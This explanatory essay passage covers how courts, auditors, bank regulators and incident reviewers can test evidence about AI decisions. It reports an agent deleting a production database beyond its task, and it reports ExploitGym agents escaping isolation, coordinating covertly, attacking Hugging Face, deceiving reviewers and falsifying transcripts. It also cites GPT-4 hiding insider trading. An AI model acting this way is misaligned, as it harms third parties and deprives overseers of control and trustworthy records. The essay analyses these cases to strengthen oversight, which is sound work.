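The Justice Department's representative on the committee voted against publishing the proposal. One objection is that the new rule is unnecessary, because judges can already require an expert under Rule 702 whenever the evidence needs one. Another is that the new rule could give parties a recognised way to submit machine output without a witness whom the other side can cross-examine. In its note, the committee disclaims that intention. Critics also find the wording vague, because "machine-generated" covers far more than AI and nobody has defined a simple scientific instrument.

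The objection about witnesses is the most serious of these. A judge can hardly decide whether a model's training data were adequate without hearing from someone who understands them. A party that brings such a person to court may as well call them as an expert, and then Rule 702 applies anyway. The proposed rule also wouldn't give the applicant any new right to the lender's model or data. She would still have to obtain them through the ordinary exchange of evidence before trial, where trade secrets can be an obstacle.

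The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 until 16 February 2026. A proposed rule then needs approval from two judicial committees, from the Judicial Conference and from the Supreme Court, and Congress gets at least seven months to block it, so Rule 707 could not take effect before 1 December 2027. In late 2026, an American judge who receives a printout of attribution scores must still rely on the existing rules. One of these requires whoever submits the output of a process to show that the process "produces an accurate result".

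## Testing an automated control: what financial auditors require

A judge weighs evidence about one dispute, while a financial auditor has to decide whether a control worked all year. A control is a step that a company builds into its processes to prevent or catch errors. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100,000 payments a year to its suppliers, and a rule engine checks each invoice before any money leaves:

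```
P1: if the invoice is more than 2% above the purchase order, block
P2: if nobody has recorded receiving the goods, block
P3: if the bank account differs from the supplier file, block
P4: otherwise, approve
```

If the auditor can show that this check works, she can rely on it and examine fewer individual payments.

### What makes evidence reliable

American auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's AS 1105, and auditors in many other countries follow ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Both require "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and the auditor needs more where the risk of error is higher. Appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Under both standards, more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality, so 10,000 untested explanations from one model are not much better than ten.

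Both standards rank sources similarly. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence. Original documents are more reliable than copies. A company's internal information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.

The auditor can't simply trust the payment log either. AS 1105 requires her to test whether the company-produced information she uses is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. She might compare the log with the bank's own list of payments. If the bank made 100,000 payments and the log contains 99,960 approvals, 40 payments either bypassed the check or went through it but are missing from the log.

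AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing a company's internal controls, ranks four kinds of test from least to most evidence: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and reperforming the control. For P3, the auditor could ask the accounts manager whether the software compares bank accounts, watch a clerk submit an invoice, or inspect the record of a blocked payment. To reperform the control, she would compare the account numbers on the invoice and in the supplier file herself, then check whether her result matched the software's.

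Auditors can't rely only on asking a manager how a control works, because the manager may be mistaken, unaware of a recent software update, or hiding something. Under ISA 580, the international standard on written statements from management, these statements are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own.

### Is a self-explanation a statement or a record?

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the four rules with a language model that reads the documents and decides whether to approve each invoice. For one payment, the model writes that it approved the invoice because the price was within tolerance and the bank details matched the supplier file. The auditor could treat this explanation as a log entry or as something closer to the manager's assurance.

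*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade securities, ranks evidence about them much as an auditor would. It counts an agent's own reasoning and stated confidence as "management representation", the lowest level. Logs of orders and tool calls rank higher, followed by reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model's internals, and confirmation from outsiders such as brokers. In a hypothetical example, an agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. The survey also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, usually traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager.

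In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this low ranking when they argue that a model has no access to information about how it reached its answer. The training experiments described earlier suggest that this claim is a little too strong. But the auditor doesn't need to settle the question, because an explanation that might be accurate needs just as much corroboration as one that probably isn't.

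The model's account is in some ways weaker evidence than a manager's statement. A manager who signs a false statement risks her job and possibly prosecution. The auditor can also question her about what she remembers, whereas a model queried in January about a payment from March can draw only on the file. The model's one advantage is that the auditor can test it on 1,000 altered invoices.

The stored text is still a record of what the model wrote, and the auditor may be able to check its claims. If the model wrote that the bank details matched but the two account numbers differ, she can find the error in minutes. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, and accept that they are insufficient alone when a model acts autonomously and the stakes are high. The auditor would treat a line in a rule trace for P3 as a record, though she would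 test its accuracy as she would for any other company record.

### Why four payments can be enough

With the rule engine, the auditor might test only four payments: one the software approved, and one it blocked under each of P1, P2 and P3. If a clerk compared the account numbers by eye, the auditor would want a few dozen examples from across the year, because people get tired or go on holiday. The software compares every pair of numbers the same way. ISA 330, the international standard on responding to risks, describes an automated control as consistent unless somebody changes the program or the tables and other permanent data it uses.

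The auditor therefore spends most of her time on changes to the program. She checks who can edit it, whether someone tested and approved each edit, and whether anyone raised the 2% tolerance in July and lowered it again in August. She also needs to know whether staff can release a blocked payment by hand, which would be a separate control.

AS 2201 applies the same argument to later years through a method called benchmarking. Once the auditor has tested an automated control, she can conclude in a later year, without repeating the test, that it still works. She must verify that the control hasn't changed since she tested it, and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested. After a while she has to test the control again to establish a new baseline.

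The argument depends on her four payments reaching every part of the program that matters. A handful of ordinary transactions would probably have missed Horizon's Dalmellington bug, which appeared only after some cash deliveries. She also can't tell from four payments whether 2% is a sensible tolerance.

### Fifty-nine clean runs

One correct answer from the language model is much weaker evidence. If the model gets 5% of payments wrong, it will pass a single test 95% of the time. If each test is independent and the model doesn't change, its chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $0.95^n$, which is 5.1% for 58 tests and 4.8% for 59. An auditor who tests 59 payments and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

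The number rises quickly if she wants to rule out a lower failure rate, or if one test fails:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even a rate just below 5% could mean almost 5,000 wrong decisions a year for this manufacturer.

How the auditor chooses the payments matters as much as how many she tests. Suppose one payment in 200 should be blocked. A useless model that approves everything would be right 99.5% of the time and have a 74% chance of passing a test on 59 random payments. She needs at least 59 invoices that the model ought to block, and a separate set that it ought to approve. The invoices also have to differ from one another, because 59 copies of one fake invoice with different dates would show little more than how the model handles that fake. Fraudsters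 will also look for the kind of invoice that gets through, so a model that blocks typical bad invoices may still approve ones designed to deceive it.

Running the same invoice 59 times shows only how consistently the model treats that invoice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models each prompt three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed their decision between runs in about 1% of cases, but MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 16.8%. If MiniMax-M2.5 had the same chance of departing from its usual answer in every run, that chance would be about 6%.

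A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Agents built on small models were almost perfectly repeatable but accurate only 20% to 42% of the time. Agents built on the most capable models were repeatable between 50% and 96% of the time, and none was both highly repeatable and highly accurate.

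Reperformance is harder to interpret for a language model than for a rule engine. If an auditor reruns a rule engine with the same rules and inputs and gets a different answer, something is wrong with the record or the reconstruction. A different answer from a language model may mean that somebody altered the file, or only that the model's output varies between runs. The auditor would have to run the model many times to learn which answer is usual, and the original decision could still have been an unusual one.

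The manufacturer could reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, or by running a downloaded model with fixed random seeds. That would help with replay but would not justify testing only four payments. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that small changes in spacing or punctuation, which may be as small as removing a comma, can alter a model's output. P1 compares two amounts and ignores the invoice's layout. With a language model, nobody can list the few paths that a test has to cover, even if the model always treats the same document the same way.

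Each new version of the model also needs its own tests. If the supplier updates the model four times a year, the company uses five versions that year, and the auditor needs 59 clean tests of each, or 295 in all. Ren and colleagues warn that suppliers update the models they host, so a company may be running a different version from the one it tested, possibly under the same name. Benchmarking would require the supplier to prove that nothing had changed. A company that runs a downloaded model can at least show that its files are identical to the ones it tested.

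Another option is to let the model propose payments and leave the approval to fixed rules. Ren and colleagues describe a small test of this design with financial agents. An agent acting directly accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked identity, permissions and approvals, it blocked all 36 and allowed all eight valid actions. The auditor could test that software with a few well-chosen items, but she would still need a larger sample for anything that the model reads or judges on its own.

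### What American bank regulators ask for

Banks have their own guidance on testing models, which three American regulators revised in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 and defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This definition covers the invented lender's statistical model. It probably doesn't cover the lender's rule engine, because it excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The guidance doesn't cover the lender's language model, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

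The guidance recommends testing the models it does cover on data from outside the training sample and from other periods. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, monitor it afterwards, and have independent experts challenge it. They should also keep an inventory of their models and document them adequately. A bank that buys a model whose code and data the seller keeps secret should still find ways to validate it.

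Outcomes analysis is an important test that compares a model's outputs with what later happened. It would show the lender how many approved borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the refused applicant would have repaid hers. The lender would need other evidence about people just below its threshold.

The guidance calls for testing and records rather than explanations of individual decisions. It lists interpretability measures and comparison with other models as possible ways to assess a model's design. Regulation B requires a lender to give the applicant specific reasons, but a bank supervisor who follows this guidance will look mainly at how the model performs.

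The guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

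In November the same office gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order. Under the framework (OCC, 2026), the strength of controls depends on the harm a failure could do. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. If a bank used the manufacturer's payment check, it would rank high in risk by that standard, whichever software ran it.

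The framework's assurance section calls for evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". It lists testing, documentation and auditability, supplier oversight, and internal audit with independent challenge as sources of that evidence. A model's self-explanation could be part of the documentation, but it can't replace the tests.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework does recognise the problems that undermine the four-payment test. Banks may adjust how often and how widely they validate a system to account for non-determinism and continuous updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is sensible for a payment check, because one large fraud can cost more than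 hundreds of small mistakes.

### Language models as auditors

No auditor can read 100,000 payment files, so companies have started to use one language model to check another's work. The checking model often receives the first model's description of the steps it took. Auditors might worry that a confidently worded description will lead the checking model to approve bad work.

Chen and colleagues tested this with five language models as overseers and 19 compliance tasks, collecting 4,551 usable judgments. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and budget prices. The overseer received a list of four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either met all the requirements or violated one. When it violated one, the excerpts always included a review that revealed the error.

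The researchers then presented the recommendation with no description, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or a detailed walkthrough that also claimed to have double-checked the requirement in question. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers call these descriptions procedural traces, but wrote them from templates. As evidence, the descriptions resemble self-explanations, because nothing guarantees that the assistant took the steps described.

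The overseers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when there was no description and 100% when there was a detailed one, whether or not it included the false claim. In 98.1% of these rejections, they named the requirement the recommendation had broken, so they weren't catching errors just by rejecting everything.

But three of the five also rejected much more correct work as the descriptions grew. Labelling each review with the name of the restaurant reduced the problem without removing it:

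| Share of correct work rejected | No description, no labels | Fullest description, no labels | No description, labels | Fullest description, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the rates for the two Claude models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and the trend across the four levels of description was too weak to distinguish from chance. These two models also almost never changed their answers between runs, so they were repeating many of their mistakes. This is another reason not to treat agreement between reruns as proof.

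In about 60% of the wrongful rejections without labels, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared once the researchers added labels. In many of the remaining rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met. The overseer's reasons are themselves self-explanations, but the effect of the labels on its decisions supports the first one.

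Chen and colleagues conclude that claims of careful checking, rather than length alone, make the overseers suspicious. They point out that the rejection rate stopped rising between the two longest descriptions. But in the printed example, those two descriptions have seven and eight steps, so they barely differ in length. A better test would include a long description that made no claims about checking.

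The result about catching errors is also narrow, because each bad recommendation broke one requirement and the proof was on the screen. The experiment doesn't cover errors where the records themselves are wrong. In a real payment fraud, for example, the supplier file might contain the fraudster's bank account, and a false assurance that somebody had verified the account could do much more damage.

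The extra suspicion could be expensive for the manufacturer. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the researchers calculate that adding the detailed description catches about seven more errors but causes 105 more false alarms. The description is worth adding only if a missed error costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. Far fewer than half of payments are wrong. If one in 200 should be blocked and the same rates applied, the description would catch less than one more error in 10,000 payments and cause about 2,090 more false alarms. A missed error would then have to cost roughly 3,000 times as much as a false alarm.

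An auditor who wants to use a language model to check another model's payment decisions should therefore test it on payments she knows are correct as well as on bad ones. She can label every document with its invoice number and have the checker judge the payment before it sees any explanation of how the first model decided. She shouldn't rely on the checker's confidence to filter out false alarms. Qwen3-Next-80B was about as confident when it wrongly rejected correct work (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted it (94.9).

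## The PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face attack: what incident reviewers could establish

Unlike a financial auditor, who chooses her tests before anything has gone wrong, an incident reviewer has to work with whatever records survive. Reviewers had a short log and a confession after the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, and more than a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for anyone to read in full, after the Hugging Face attack that July.

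### A deleted database and a confession

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume. That volume held the live customer database, and Railway kept the recent backups there too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single call to Railway deleted both in nine seconds.

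Crane then asked the agent to explain its actions and published its reply, which listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked this guess or read Railway's documentation.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advised readers to take the details with a grain of salt, since the chatbot had supplied some of them. Some of its statements need more salt than others:

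| Statement in the confession | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the volume | Railway's log of the call |
| Nobody asked it to | Crane's messages to the agent |
| It did not read the documentation first | Cursor's list of what the agent opened, if the list is complete |
| It broke its rules | The text of the rules, set beside the call |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | None |
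| It deleted the volume to fix the mismatch | None, though the order of events fits |

A reviewer could have written the first four statements from the session record without asking the agent anything. The agent could have done the same, because that record was part of the text it was answering from, so the accuracy of those statements is not evidence that it could correctly explain why it had acted.

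The last two are claims about the agent's reasons, and the execution log is consistent with several versions of them. The agent may have guessed wrongly about staging, never considered what else was on the volume, or considered the risk and gone ahead. The call to Railway would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A clear label on the volume might stop an agent that hadn't considered what else was there, but it would do little to stop one that had considered the risk and accepted it.

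People easily come to treat claims of this kind as facts. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The entry labels the summary as AI-generated, and reviewers could not establish a misinterpretation from any log.

The confession also drew attention away from causes that anybody could check. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete a production volume. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and it stored the backups with the data they were meant to protect. Crane blamed Railway's infrastructure as well as the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS got its data back after a 30-hour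 outage. A reviewer could recommend changes to the token, the confirmation step and the backups to prevent a repeat, without determining what the agent had been thinking.

### Why the confession is a new output

It is natural to read the confession as a memory, but a language model produces one in roughly this way:

1. While it works, the model computes each action from the text in front of it.
2. The software records the action as text. It doesn't record a reason unless the model wrote one down.
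3. When Crane asks for an explanation, the software sends the model the conversation so far, including the rules, the deletion and his question.
4. The model generates an answer from that text, one piece at a time.

In the fourth step, the model generates a new answer rather than looking up a stored reason, and Crane's question is one of the causes of that answer. Asking why the agent ignored its rules, when the model can see both the rules and the deletion in the conversation, invites a confession. The model might well write an equally contrite one if the deletion had never happened and someone had simply pasted an account of it into the conversation.

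Some information about the original decision could still reach the model's later answer. When the same model processes the earlier text again, it goes through much the same internal computation, and the software may even have kept some of the intermediate results. The training experiments described earlier also suggest that models can learn to report a little about themselves. But nobody can tell from the wording of a confession whether it drew on information about the original decision.

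A reviewer could test the model's confession by giving the session record to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If the two confessions matched, the original probably contained only what an outsider could have inferred from the record.

She could also rebuild the system with dummy data and restart the agent just before the deletion, 100 times with the volume labelled as live customer data and 100 times without the label. If the agent deleted the volume in 30 of the unlabelled runs and one of the labelled ones, the missing information clearly mattered, which would fit the story about a guess. If the label made no difference, the story would look doubtful. She would need the same model version and the full session, including any reasoning the agent wrote before it called Railway, which would be better evidence than the confession.

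### The July attack

Investigators of the second incident did have such reasoning. On 7 July 2026 OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw and prove it had done so by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw didn't make this possible, which the test's creators had not intended.

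The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a system they all used to install software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company locked the last of them out on 13 July.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the evidence at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their two main sources were the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

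OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed to know what was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285, found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample would make intrusion look like the agents' main activity. OpenAI later supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the investigators had records of a bit over 90% of that activity.

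### How the investigators established a motive

The investigators concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. Before she started, Cotra had assumed the obvious explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tests.

The best evidence is that the agents already had a way to work out the flag for any task, so stealing the flags would have gained them almost nothing. One agent suggested the method within an hour of the board's creation. Another, which had obtained its flag legitimately, later confirmed that the method gave the same result.

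According to their reasoning text, the agents carried on because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. The agent that started the board warned its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". Another, quoted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, decided against trying a new cheat because it "would fail strict judge". Several hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the scoring worked.

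The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their calculated flags on the first day and passed. From an execution log alone, the next four days would look senseless, because agents that already had the answers broke into another company for no visible benefit. To understand an action based on a false belief, a reviewer needs some record of that belief, which in this case was in the chains of thought and the messages.

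That record deserves more trust than the PocketOS confession, because the agents wrote their reasoning before they acted and many of their messages led other agents to take on work. The agents' behaviour also partly fits the stated motive. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents reported no sign of a connection.

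The general fall in activity after 11 July is much weaker support. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

The planted-hint experiments found that models often leave a simple influence out of their reasoning, but disclose influences more often when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A break-in lasting several days and coordinated among hundreds of agents is clearly that kind of task. The reasoning is therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to find, but weaker evidence of why they were willing to take part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in because it might help the others' research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A habit learned in training could have produced the same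 behaviour without appearing recognisably in the text.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Cotra explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had left their chains of thought unaltered, which helped the investigators notice entries that didn't fit. All the false entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

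### Six days on site

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The company invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. The extra visits changed the findings considerably. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of the agent that had been handing out much of the work. They discovered the falsified entries on their second-to-last day.

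OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The team agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement left out how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigation also did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or how some went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

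OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. A private version for the company had more than 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The public version paraphrases the rest, sometimes with notes where the investigators weren't sure what the agent had meant. Readers can't check these paraphrases against the original text, which is terse and full of private abbreviations.

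The team couldn't run the main model, which limited any finding about motive more than anything else. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and barred its own researchers from accessing it. The other agents, about 5%, were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that the team could use.

With access to the research model, the investigators could have attempted a counterfactual test by rebuilding the original test in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face, telling half the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, and comparing how many in each half attacked. If fear of the scorer drove the attack, far fewer agents should have attacked in the half told this. Without that comparison, the finding rests on what the agents wrote and how well it fits what they did,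 which is a reasonable basis for the conclusion but weaker evidence than a rerun would have provided.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days could have finished three million-token transcripts and part of a fourth.

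The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which were hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could and otherwise had to rely on the agents, which Wijk and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

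Some of the errors favoured the agent under review, whose point of view Sol tended to adopt. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a false, harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The models that checked restaurant recommendations in the previous section erred the other way and rejected too much good work, so a reviewer can't assume she knows whether a checking model will be too lenient or too strict.

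Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and copies of it had cooperated with other agents in the attack. The investigators saw no case of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their warning that relying on Sol could weaken the investigation. One precaution would be to have another company's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts and have people check where the two models disagree. This wouldn't catch mistakes that both models make, but it would remove the most awkward conflict of interest.

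These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The finding that the agents already had their answers rests on a few messages and a comparison that a person can check. Claims about how common something was depend much more on automated sorting. The team merged two categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, because its classifier had so much trouble telling them apart.

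### Was the investigation independent?

After the report came out, critics argued that it shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and the questions, could remove passages, and had commented on the report's emphasis and tone as well as its accuracy. It could also decline to invite the same researchers again. Some critics wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious AI incidents, with the kind of access that air accident investigators have. Platformer points out that OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily and didn't have to make this much detail public.

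Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the credits. They state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text mentions it. In a footnote, they admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims, and note that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked.

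Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own view and judge whether the investigators were competent or too friendly. She concedes that the team didn't share its code or the prompts it gave the analysis agents, but thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine".

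That is fair based on the published evidence. Readers can evaluate the argument about the flags, but they can't tell whether the 30 verbatim extracts are typical of the 1,300 transcripts. For that, they have to trust people who relied on Sol.

The footnote is a more serious concession than the redaction rights, because readers can't tell which judgements it affected. But the report's main findings are unfavourable to OpenAI, whose supposedly isolated agents organised a large attack on another company. If the relationship softened the report, it more likely affected the tone than the facts. The scope did more harm, because although the reviewers could explain what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face, OpenAI's terms prevented them from explaining how the company had come to train agents that would behave like this.

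OpenAI's own account doesn't fully solve the problem, because it isn't independent of the outside assessment. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, and it lists the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers that helped validate its key findings. Where the two reports agree, a reader can't count them as independent evidence. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

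### Records that the agent cannot reach

Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a METR article published after the investigation, that recent incidents have been fairly easy to notice because the agents left so much evidence. If an agent might be an adversary, Rein recommends that the company treat its transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical part of its security.

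For the invented lender, this would mean the following:

1. The software that carries out an action writes the log entry. The loan agent can request a refusal letter, but the mailing system records that it sent one.
2. The mailing system immediately copies the entry to a separate machine, and the agent has no password or token for it.
3. That machine accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones.
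4. A different organisation keeps its own record of the same event where possible. The credit agency, for example, logs each request for the applicant's file.

PocketOS lost its backups because they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A log on that volume would have been lost too, but the agent could not reach Railway's record of the call. In the July incident, some agents noticed that they could change log files in their own workspace, but correctly concluded that the copy that mattered was elsewhere.

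The fourth step is the most valuable in a dispute. Hugging Face's servers recorded the requests that reached them, regardless of what appeared in OpenAI's transcripts. An investigator who compares the two sets of records can find an action that is missing from one set or described wrongly in it.

### How a hash chain works

If records are kept on another machine, the person who runs that machine can still change them. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one.

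In a chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software joins the two texts before calculating the new code $h_i$.

A toy version shows the mechanism. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry, and keep the last two digits, starting from a code of 0. The lender logs a debt ratio of 45%, then 10 months in the job, then 1 for a refusal. Later an employee changes the 10 to 14:

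| Entry | Original log | Code | Altered log | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio (%) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Months in job | 10 | 25 | 14 | 29 |
| Decision | 1 | 76 | 1 | 04 |

If the employee changes the entry but leaves the old codes in place, anybody who recalculates them will get 29 where the log has 25. The change also alters every later code, so a reviewer who knows only that the last one should be 76 can still detect it.

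The toy function is easy to cheat, because 110 months would also give 25. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible codes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same code.

An employee who controls the whole log can still change the 10, recalculate everything after it, and leave a consistent chain. The lender therefore has to send the latest code regularly to an outsider, such as its auditor, who doesn't need to see any customer data. If she received 76 on Monday and the log produces 04 for the same entry on Friday, somebody has rewritten it. She can also tell if entries have been cut off the end, because the code she holds will no longer match any point in the chain.

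An intruder can rewrite any entry logged since the last code was sent, so the interval between codes matters. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a log that sent its code once an hour would have left plenty of time to remove the evidence. Copying each entry to another machine immediately closes most of that gap. This need not slow the system too much, given the few milliseconds reported earlier for tamper-evident records.

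A chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it. If a loan agent misreads a payslip, the chain will protect the wrong figure from any later change. Horizon's Dalmellington bug would also have produced a valid chain. A chain would have exposed Fujitsu staff who altered or deleted old transactions, but not necessarily a new transaction that they entered in a subpostmaster's name. It would not have exposed the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts either. To detect false entries like these, a reviewer needs a second record from a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the payslip, the delivery paperwork or another company's server.

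### Articles 12 and 73 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor the system in use. Other articles require the companies that supply and use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed Article 12, along with other provisions, until December 2027.

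The invented lender's system would count as high-risk, but the lender could arguably comply by keeping only an execution log. Article 12 requires the logging of events, but not of the system's reasons, and it doesn't require hash chains or storage that the system can't reach. Six months is also short for a dispute. If an applicant talks to neighbours a year later and begins to suspect discrimination, the lender may already have lawfully deleted the log.

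Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could apply if the lender's model had been refusing people because of their ethnic origin. The supplier of a high-risk system must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must normally do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

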